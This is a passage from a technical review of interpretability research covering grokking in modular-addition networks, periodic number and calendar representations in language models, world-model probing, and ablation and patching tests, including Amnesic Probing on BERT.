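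Structure in a failing network can therefore be an early sign of success, but it would be hard to recognize as one at the time. The researchers knew the five key frequencies from the finished network, but someone with only the network from pass 5,000 would have 56 candidates. The embeddings would not help much, because their weight became sharply concentrated on a few frequencies only during cleanup. A network may also never succeed, since these networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

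Restricted loss can also make memorization look like a general rule. Suppose a lookup table has memorized 30% of the sums and guesses at random on the rest. Among the 113 pairs that add up to a given number, about 34 get the right answer, while each wrong answer comes up 0.7 times on average. Averaging the table's scores over those pairs would give the right answer almost every time, even though the table contains no rule. Keeping only a few wave patterns has a similar effect, because each pattern covers the whole grid.

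In the actual network, restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorization phase, which suggests that averaging memorized answers did little to lower it. Excluded loss is still the better evidence because it is measured on the memorized sums after removing patterns instead of isolating them, and removing them would hardly affect a lookup table.

### Networks trained on partly wrong answers

A trained network can also contain both memorized answers and a general rule. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, using half of all possible sums and randomizing the answers to 35% of those. Without regularization, the networks learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly all new sums right.

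The researchers scored each hidden unit by how periodic its weights were. If a list of weights has strength s₁, s₂ and so on at its various Fourier components, its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

IPR = Σ s_k⁴ / (Σ s_k²)²

A list with all its strength in one component scores 1, and a list with equal strength in n components scores 1/n. In networks trained on correct answers, most units had low scores before grokking and high ones afterwards. The networks that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers had two separate groups of units, one with high scores and one with low scores.

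Doshi and colleagues then deleted units. When they deleted the least periodic ones first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on new sums. When they deleted the most periodic ones first, it lost its accuracy on new sums but still gave the memorized wrong answers. These networks therefore used their periodic units to apply the rule.

Regularization methods got rid of the wrong answers in different ways. Weight decay left few low-scoring units. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity, kept those units but weakened them, so they still held memorized answers that no longer decided the output. This is the opposite of a network in which memorized answers hide a general rule.

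With too many wrong answers or too few training sums, the networks memorized everything and were at chance on new sums.

### Keeping one frequency per unit

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, looked for a hidden rule in networks trained on far noisier data. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, using half of all sums and making up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At 80%, the training set has about 1,277 right answers and 5,107 wrong ones.

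The data still contain a rule to find, because the wrong answers are spread evenly over 112 possible errors. Any particular error, such as being 3 too high, occurs only about 46 times, and the right answer is 28 times as common. But the networks were large enough to memorize the wrong answers too, and under heavy noise they did badly on new sums.

Liu and Lu then filtered the weights. Each hidden unit has three lists of 113 weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. The filter finds the strongest frequency in the list for the answers and deletes every other frequency from all three lists. Filtering brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%, even in networks trained with 80% wrong answers. The deleted parts, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong training answers but were of little use on new sums.

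Liu and Lu conclude that the networks had learned the rule but the memorized answers masked it. However, the filter came from a known solution to the task, a dependence they acknowledge, so it might have supplied the rule instead of uncovering it.

A little trigonometry shows how much the filter supplies. Suppose that after filtering, a unit's weights are cos(ωa + α) for the first number, cos(ωb + β) for the second and cos(ωc + γ) for each answer c. If the unit squares its input, which is the case where an exact solution is known, the result includes the product

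2 cos(ωa + α) cos(ωb + β) = cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β)

Multiplying the a + b part by the weight for answer c gives, among other terms,

½ cos(ω(a + b − c) + α + β − γ)

If γ = α + β in every unit, this term is always largest when c is the correct sum, so the units' contributions add up. If the offsets are unrelated, the term is largest at different answers in different units, and the contributions mostly cancel out. The filter guarantees that the weights are waves, but it doesn't change the offsets, which come from the network. Liu and Lu found that γ was close to α + β, although the match worsened as they added noise.

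However, a weak match may be enough. In the widest networks, with 4,097 units, each of the 56 frequencies has about 73 units on average. The combined effect of a slight tendency towards the right offsets grows in proportion to the number of units, while that of random deviations grows only with its square root. The filter could therefore turn a trace of the correct training answers into a working rule, even if that trace was too weak to count as a mechanism in the original network. The filter also raised accuracy on new sums in networks trained without any wrong answers, which fits either view.

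Better evidence comes from an experiment that makes no use of frequencies. After training, Liu and Lu swapped the ReLU in each hidden unit for a reversed version that keeps negative inputs and flips their sign. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers. The two functions have a part in common:

ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, reversed ReLU(x) = |x|/2 − x/2

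The rule apparently depends mainly on the shared |x|/2 part, while the memorized answers need the exact shape of the original function. The swap contains no information about addition or waves, so it could not have supplied the rule.

A direct control for the filter would be to train the same networks on completely random answers, so that 112 out of every 113 are wrong. The highest noise level Liu and Lu tried was 80%. If the filter only uncovers structure already in the network, accuracy after filtering should be at chance, about 0.9%. The argument about offsets suggests that it would be.

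Random answers would remove both a masked mechanism and a faint trace, so they could not distinguish between the two. One could instead check where the unfiltered network ranks the correct answer on new sums. The correct answer should usually be among the top few of the 113 if a working rule is only narrowly outweighed by memorized answers, and much closer to the middle if the weights contain just a trace.

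The filter also affected a transformer, though less strongly. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its last layer raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the wrong training answers from 100% to 36.8%. This network already got most new sums right without the filter, so the result is weak evidence about networks that fail.

Deleting whole units, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped much less than the filter. The rule was spread over units that also stored wrong answers, so the division into two groups at 35% noise doesn't seem to hold in general. Such a division isn't necessary in theory either. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyzed simple models in which some labels follow a rule and the others are random. With enough capacity, a single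 set of weights can both learn the rule and memorize the exceptions. Someone who inspects units one at a time may therefore miss a rule the network has learned.

### Forty-two runs of the same recipe

Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 in 42 runs. Only five runs reached the 70% threshold, which allows a direct comparison of successful and failing networks. In another 42 runs, on addition modulo 7, 39 reached the threshold.

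In one measurement, Ootani took the network's score for the correct answer on every pair of numbers, decomposed the resulting grid into waves, and measured how much of it was concentrated at a single frequency. At modulus 10, this concentration averaged 0.21 in the generalizing runs and 0.06 in the memorizing ones. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.65 at modulus 10 and 0.37 at modulus 7, where the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.08.

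This apparently successful test is partly circular, as Ootani says. Because the task is periodic, a network that answers correctly will have a periodic output almost by construction, so the measure mostly reflects which networks got the answers right.

This problem doesn't affect the embeddings, because a network could be accurate without periodic embeddings. Their periodicity was essentially unrelated to accuracy at either modulus. At modulus 10, the embeddings of more accurate networks tended to use fewer dimensions (a correlation of −0.55), but this correlation disappeared at modulus 7.

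The result may not carry over to larger networks. Each embedding has only 16 dimensions, and the model had already trained briefly on web text, so the digit embeddings were not random at the start. With seven digits, there are also only three possible frequencies, so at least a third of any embedding's variation falls on one of them, whether or not the network has learned anything. With 113 numbers and 56 frequencies, a concentration on five or six is much more surprising.

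Some of the runs below the threshold had also learned something. In a larger set of runs on addition modulo 10, 27% passed and the average best accuracy was 40%, so the runs that did not pass must have averaged between 18% and 29%, compared with 10% for guessing. Part of that gap is luck, because the average uses each run's best accuracy, but some of these networks may well have learned part of a mechanism.

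### Periodic embeddings in slow and failed runs

Two papers from 2026 tested which changes to the transformer's design speed up grokking, and both measured periodic structure in the trained networks. Their slow and failed runs could show whether circles appear in networks that have not generalized.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added layer normalization, which gives activations a standard average and spread, at different points in a one-layer transformer. They measured periodicity by comparing how much the embeddings vary between frequencies with how much they vary within each one, and treated values above 1 as clear structure. On average across five seeds, the designs that generalized earlier also scored above 1 earlier. All four designs compared eventually developed periodic embeddings and solved the task.

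The slower networks were therefore also slower to form clean circles. A network that lagged behind would probably not have shown a clear circle long before it generalized, which agrees with the late sharpening that Nanda and colleagues saw. In a fifth design, Singh and colleagues normalized only the inputs that determine the attention weights, and the network had not generalized after 10,000 passes. They did not include it among the four whose embeddings they compared, although it would have been the most informative case.

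Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced all activation vectors in a transformer's residual stream to have length 1. On addition modulo 113, this cut the average time to generalize from 54,160 epochs to about 2,400. The successful designs kept over 99% accuracy with only the five strongest frequencies in their output, so they all seem to have relied on a few frequencies.

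The clarity of the waves did not predict performance well. In the standard network, a single frequency explained up to 54% of the variation in the middle layer. In the length-1 network with weight decay, no frequency explained more than about 29%, and several of the main ones explained less than 10%. Yet this network reached 100% accuracy in all ten runs, much sooner than the standard network. A strict threshold for periodic structure would have excluded it, much as a search for grid cells would have missed most networks that could track their position.

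Yildirim also built a version with perfect circles already in place by setting ten dimensions of the embeddings to sines and cosines at five suitable frequencies. Before training, this network still performed at chance because its later layers had random weights. With weight decay, it needed 2,120 passes on average to generalize, compared with 2,400 for the same design with random embeddings, so forming the circles was apparently a small part of what the network had to learn.

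The paper's clearest failures are on a different task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, where the order matters. The length-1 networks fitted the training examples in all 20 runs but stayed near chance on new ones. However, known solutions to this task don't use circles, so the presence or absence of a circle in those networks would be weak evidence about false positives in modular addition.

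### False positives at different places in the network

None of these studies reports a false-positive rate, but they include enough failing networks to show that the rate depends on where researchers look for structure. If researchers treated neural collapse on the training images as a sign of generalization, the rate would be close to 100% among large networks. Measuring collapse on new images would not fix the test, because successful networks don't fully collapse there either.

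How often failing networks have interpretable-looking structure in their embeddings seems to depend on the size of the problem. In Ootani's tiny networks, periodicity was unrelated to accuracy, so any periodicity threshold would accept about the same share of memorizing runs as of generalizing ones. In transformers trained on addition modulo 113, clean circles formed at about the time accuracy rose, so a failing network of that kind should rarely have one unless someone put it there or training stopped just before the rise.

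Periodic units were uncommon in the hidden layer of networks that had only memorized. Networks trained on mostly wrong answers are harder to classify. If 20 such networks fail and all have periodic units, the false positive rate depends entirely on what the filter does, which is disputed. All 20 are false positives if the units carry only a faint trace of a rule, but none counts towards the rate if they carry a real rule that is masked.

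A periodic output should rarely be a false positive for generalization, but there is little point in measuring it because testing the network on new sums is easier and directly shows whether it generalizes.

Pairs of training runs that differ only in rounding could be used to estimate how often circles appear in the embeddings and hidden layers of networks that fail to generalize. Ootani trained a network twice from each of 300 seeds, changing only the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding. The two runs in each pair had the same training sums, starting weights and order of examples. In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run generalized and the other did not, although the total number of runs that generalized changed only from 74 to 81. If researchers could get 49 such pairs at modulus 113, and none of the failing runs had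 a circle, the false-positive rate for circles would very probably be below 6%.

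## Language models with orderly number and calendar geometry that fail at arithmetic

Language models are trained on ordinary text, unlike the modular addition networks, which were trained almost entirely on sums. Training on ordinary text can produce the geometry that a theory of arithmetic predicts even if the model learns no arithmetic.

### Waves in number embeddings

Many language models treat each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token with its own embedding. Fu and colleagues put these embeddings in numerical order and measured how strongly they vary at each period. For example, a wave of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value at 7, 17 and 27.

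All the language models examined, including GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, share peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings, have the same peaks. The counts of numbers in the training text also have them, probably because people favour round numbers.

It is tempting to conclude that all these models represent a number's last digit and whether it is even. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by T, and scored them on numbers left out of the probe's training. They reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

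κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. A κ of 85 at T = 10 means the probe gets 86.5% of last digits right.

For a fair comparison, each model had roughly 300 million weights and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The designs included a transformer, an LSTM, and a Gated DeltaNet, which is newer and, like an LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running summary.

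| | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ at period 2 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's wave at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, yet the probe could not recover last digits from it.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can predict a number's remainder after division by T better than chance only if the embeddings contain a wave of period T or one of its harmonics, such as period 5 for T = 10. They also proved that such a wave isn't sufficient, because for any strength of wave, there are embeddings with that strength on which every linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

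The proof of the second part uses embeddings that are single numbers:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder when n is divided by T, and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. Take T = 2, so that r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and let A = 2. The first ten embeddings for two values of B are:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
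| B = 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| B = 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 14 |

Subtracting the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings from the sum of the even numbers' embeddings measures the wave of period 2. The result is 1 − 11 = −10 for the first row and 30 − 40 = −10 for the second, so the wave is equally strong in both.

In the first row, a cut at 1 separates the even numbers from the odd ones perfectly. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, so the best single cut classifies six out of ten correctly. With 1,000 numbers, it would classify 501 correctly, or 50.1%.

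The two rows differ in within-class scatter, which is how much the embeddings of numbers with the same remainder vary. In both rows, the average embedding of the odd numbers is 2 above that of the even numbers, but the even numbers' embeddings span 0.4 in the first row and 12 in the second. The strength of the wave depends only on the averages, while a probe works only if the gap between the averages is large compared with the scatter.

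Both parts of the theorem need a small qualification. Suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so the embeddings contain no wave of period 2, yet classifying negative values as even and positive values as odd gets four of the six right. The first part still holds for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit to such data gives the embedding zero weight.

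The second part is about a wave's total strength, not whether it stands out as a spike. With B = 4, the embeddings would be 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a straight line with no spike at period 2, though the sum would still come to −10. With B = 3, the spike is modest, with about 1.6 times the power of the nearest other frequency, so the conclusion still holds.

The LSTM is a real example. Its averages for the ten last digits were further apart than the transformer's, but mostly in directions where numbers with the same last digit also varied a lot. Fu and colleagues measured the ratio of the gap between averages to the scatter among numbers with the same last digit. In the direction where this ratio is largest, it was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

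Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding skip connections raised κ to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The scatter also became less lopsided, as the ratio between its variance in the widest and narrowest directions fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

### What the remainders depend on

To find out where the spikes and the remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered text or limited how much of it the model could use at once. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the probe's performance did not:

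| Change | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view at once | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view at once | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | Chance |

In the last version, the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only each number's overall frequency. A "7" might replace "1984", for example. The model could learn nothing about a number from its surroundings, but its embeddings still had the spikes, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them.

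The remainders depend on richer information, including which words and other numbers appear nearby, but this also comes from ordinary text. A high κ therefore shows that the model has learned something about how people use numbers, but it doesn't show that the model can calculate with them.

In these experiments, failure means that a linear probe could not read a number's remainder from its embedding. The LSTM was never tested on computing remainders, and its later layers might have been able to do so, since numbers can have different embeddings even when no linear probe can sort them by remainder. The only behavioural comparison used models that Fu and colleagues trained further on addition of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The model first trained on normal text learned faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This is weak evidence that readable remainders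 help, because random replacement also removes everything else that text reveals about numbers, such as which are large.

A network can also learn to add without representing remainders in a form that probes can read. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums small enough for every number to be a single token. Probes for remainders stayed near chance in all four runs, but at least one of the networks learned to add pairs it had not seen. When the numbers had up to nine digits and spanned several tokens, the probes were nearly perfect. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, so the task requires remainders.

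### Calendar circles and calendar arithmetic

GPT-2 is a clearer case of behavioural failure, because it represents the months in a circle but answers month questions incorrectly. Engels and colleagues also asked about weekdays, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and tested a third model, Mistral 7B. They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

| | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
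|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

All three models have calendar circles. Researchers found GPT-2's by sorting about 25,000 SAE units into 1,000 groups and looking through roughly half of the groups. Three groups showed clear circles, for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. Each circle was in calendar order, so it is less likely to be an accident of searching so many groups than a circle in arbitrary order would be. A theory based on word counts also predicts the circle of months.

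Even in the larger models, the circles do not reliably predict performance. Llama 3 8B got 99% of the month questions right but only 59% of the weekday questions. Both larger models also did very poorly on the same problems in plain notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Engels and colleagues then tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles. They moved the activation for the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

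They did not run this experiment on GPT-2. Its circle may still help it predict, for example, which month a text will mention next, but the low scores make it very unlikely that GPT-2 uses the circle for calendar arithmetic.

The interventions on the larger models show that later layers read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that the models find the answer by moving around it. Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead. Feucht and colleagues found that most of the model's errors on intervals within one cycle came on questions that run past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. These errors fit addition because, on a circle, going from December to February is no harder than going from March to May.

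Llama's addition relies on waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which also appear in GPT-2's number embeddings. Fu and colleagues' probes of GPT-2 scored 99.4, 98.5 and 99.9 at those periods. GPT-2 therefore has a circle of months and number embeddings from which a probe can recover the relevant remainders, but it does no better than guessing on the calendar questions. This suggests that GPT-2 lacks the calculation that would connect these representations, although the probes used numerals and the calendar questions spelled the numbers out.

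Scores on such questions also depend on the wording. With a different prompt, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 92% on weekdays and 82% on months, whereas Engels and colleagues found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B did better on months. A model that fails with one prompt may do better with another, and Engels and colleagues used only one prompt for each calendar task.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

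Calling the pattern a circle suggests that the points between two days are meaningful too. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved a day's activation around it in equal steps. In an early layer of Llama, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

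Times of day shifted the activations along Llama's ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved the day's activation along the ring in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the hour the model predicted hardly changed. Moving the activation equally far in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times changed the prediction by one or two hours.

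The models arrange the days in calendar order and respond to which day it is. But the smooth curve between the days came from the researchers' fit, and Llama seems to use seven separate positions.

### A number helix and its errors

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activation for a number as a term linear in the number plus four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they called a generalized helix. They found it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly added two numbers below 100 in 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of cases, respectively.

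These models mostly succeed at addition, and there is good evidence that they use the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activation for the first number in a sum with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, then measured how much the score rose for the new sum's answer. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation and 6.13 for nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result depends on fitting them in the correct order.

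The helix explains less about other tasks. GPT-J got 97.8% of problems right when asked to divide by 5 and round down, better than it did on addition, but the helix did worse than the principal components on that task. The helix also did worse on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0. So even when a model succeeds at a task, its accuracy doesn't guarantee that the structure fits well.

GPT-J's mistakes in addition look like those of a real mechanism that sometimes fails at the output. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If a candidate's score is the equally weighted sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the correct answer, then the correct answer scores 4. A number off by 10 matches the correct answer on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 and scores 3.81, while a number off by 1 scores only 1.12.

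Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that answers that are 10 too low come from the step that turns the helix into an answer, rather than from a failure to carry, because these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices, and the evidence for a helix of the answer was weaker in Llama, the best of the three models at addition.

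They also showed that a nearly perfect fit can be useless for the task. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number activations had an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers using positions along this line, fewer than 20% of the sums were correct for answers below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

The arithmetic fails because addition needs more precision than the line has. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 29 × √0.003, or about 1.6. Adding two numbers raises this to about 2.2, but the result must be within 0.5 of the correct answer. With normally distributed errors, that would happen about 18% of the time.

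### Good predictions without the expected world model

A world model is a set of states and rules that determines what can happen next, such as the position on a board and the rules of the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's accurate predictions show that it has a world model.

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on simulated planetary orbits, predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. After further training on 1% of the true forces from our own solar system, it predicted the force on each planet poorly. In a larger version of this test with 10,000 solar systems, a search for a formula that described the network's answers found a different one for each sample of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from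 a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues gave each position in the board game Othello a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few labelled games. A network that treats the board as the state of the game should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should not consistently give the same label to different positions. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843.

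The trained networks seemed to group positions by their legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Such a network could predict moves well without tracking the whole position.

Vafa and others (2024) compared generative models with an automaton, an explicit list of states and the moves between them. According to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), they tested whether the models distinguished correctly between sequences, and found that the models had not learned the automaton. The 2026 paper also cites them for the warning that probes can make an unsound world model look sound.

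### In defence of the probes

A defender of probes can reply that most of these probe results were correct. GPT-2 does have a circle of months, and the LSTM's embeddings do lack linearly readable remainders. The mistake is to conclude from a correct result that the model can do the arithmetic. On this view, Fu and colleagues' results favour probes, since a probe on new numbers distinguished the transformer from the LSTM when the spikes did not.

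For Othello, interventions provide evidence that a model uses the board information found inside it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes work from 2023 arguing that the board information recovered by linear probes is causally connected to the model's behavior, and work from 2024 finding that the model's representation of the board is fragmented. Both can be true, because a network could use information about some squares to choose legal moves without representing the board completely and consistently.

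Vafa and colleagues' test also differs in measuring how a network learns a new task. Learning random labels for whole positions may be an unfair task for a network that represents the board square by square, because nothing about the individual squares predicts the label. But networks that did better on this test also tended to be better at learning more natural tasks, such as telling which player has more discs, so the test isn't merely artificial.

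Another weakness of the orbit experiment is that Vafa and colleagues gave the planets' masses, which affect the forces, to the comparison model but not to the network. The network saw only positions, from which it could infer very little about a planet's mass, because mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Jupiter moves the sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, which is less than the steps of about 0.014 in the network's coordinates. The missing masses could explain much of the failure across thousands of solar systems. They are a weaker explanation for the poor predictions in our own solar system, where the planets' masses are fixed and the network had some of the true forces to learn from.

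## Ablation and patching as tests of use

Engels and colleagues could tell that Mistral and Llama use their circle of months because moving a point on it changed the models' answers. The same experiment would be harder to interpret on GPT-2, whose answers are already no better than guesses.

### Removing, keeping and swapping

If removing a structure damages a behaviour, the structure was necessary for it, at least in that network and on those inputs. For example, if a network that does clock arithmetic represents the numbers as points on a circle, a researcher could move every point to the centre and check whether 7 + 8 still comes out as 3. If the network can still do the task when the researcher keeps the circle and overwrites everything else, the circle is sufficient.

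Activation patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run receives the copied activations. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, activations from a different prompt overwrite those in the normal run, which tests whether the original activations are necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, activations from the normal run overwrite those in the run on the different prompt, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

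Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a network produces an answer if either of two parts supports it. Noising one part changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer requires both parts, noising either one prevents it, while denoising one alone does nothing.

Neither test shows what the structure represents, because a circle that stored something other than the number's value might also be necessary. A swap with a predicted outcome is a more specific test. For example, turning the point for 7 forward by 60 degrees should change the answer from 3 to 5, rather than to one of the ten other wrong answers. Random damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer across many sums.

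### Testing a network that is already at chance

With twelve possible answers, a failing network gets about 8% of new sums right by chance. It will still get about 8% right after a researcher removes any part of it, so no part appears necessary when judged by accuracy alone.

If a network does much better on new sums when the researcher keeps only the circle, other parts of the network may have been masking a working mechanism. Restricted loss is based on this idea.

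To test whether a network needs a structure, researchers must remove it and track a measure that can still get worse, or at least change. In a memorizing network, this can be the loss on training examples, as with excluded loss. In an untrained network, it has to be the output distribution, the probabilities the network gives to all the answers, with KL divergence measuring how much they change. Removing almost anything changes these probabilities a little, so researchers also need to remove something else of the same size and compare the effects.

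Swaps are more informative because the theory predicts which probability should rise. Suppose turning the point for 7 forward by 60 degrees has this effect on a failing network's probabilities for 7 + 8:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The network answers 11 both times, but the log of the ratio between the probabilities of 5 and 3 rose from −1.6 to 1.6. If this happens consistently, the circle is probably part of a real mechanism whose effect is too weak to determine the answer. If the circle has nothing to do with addition, the predicted answer should gain the most in only about one sum in twelve. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such score differences because most patching effects add up on that scale, while raw probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

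In a memorizing network, the swap should change only the position on the circle and produce a sum that was not in the training data. If a researcher instead replaces the whole embedding of 7 with that of 9 in 7 + 8, the network receives 9 + 8. A network that has memorized this sum will answer 5, as the clock theory predicts, even if it has no circle.

### Properties the task never required

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can detect a property that doesn't help a network with its training task. The networks were trained to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Some were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

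Probes then classified tense as past or present, where chance accuracy is 50%. With one network design, their accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had varied. The two accuracies were also similar when probes classified the subject as singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%) and when they did the same for the object (75.5% and 76.1%).

Most of the information about tense came from pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers trained the same design on the full dataset, starting with random embeddings instead of pretrained ones lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Among networks that started with random embeddings, accuracy was again similar whether tense had been useless (63.1%) or not (63.8%). This comparison included no untrained networks, so the remaining accuracy may come from information that random layers preserve.

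In an artificial version, the task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c with accuracy well above chance, although the c had nothing to do with the task. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

The networks trained on ordinary pairs may have used tense, but these results don't show whether they did, because the probe's score would have been about the same either way.

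### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how removing a property such as part of speech changed the behaviour of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

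In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right about 94% of the time. The deletions came just before the final prediction step. Figures other than the number of directions and the KL divergence are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal | KL, property removed | KL, random removal |
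|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite accurately, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. The KL divergence was also tiny, so BERT's probabilities for all words barely changed, including those below its first choice. The random control matters most in the first row, where nearly half the damage came from the number of directions removed, regardless of what they contained.

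But the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The KL divergences were 0.13 and 0.04. BERT apparently made some use of phrase ends when it had to guess the word from its context.

An ablation test cannot show that a model uses a property if deleting random directions does just as much damage. To remove grammatical relations between words when the word was hidden from BERT, the procedure deleted 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Accuracy fell to 4.67% and the KL divergence was 7.77, and random deletion gave the same two figures. BERT may well use grammatical relations, but this test could not detect it.

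Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not predict how much a property matters. The correlation was only about 0.09, but it was based on six properties, so it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion.

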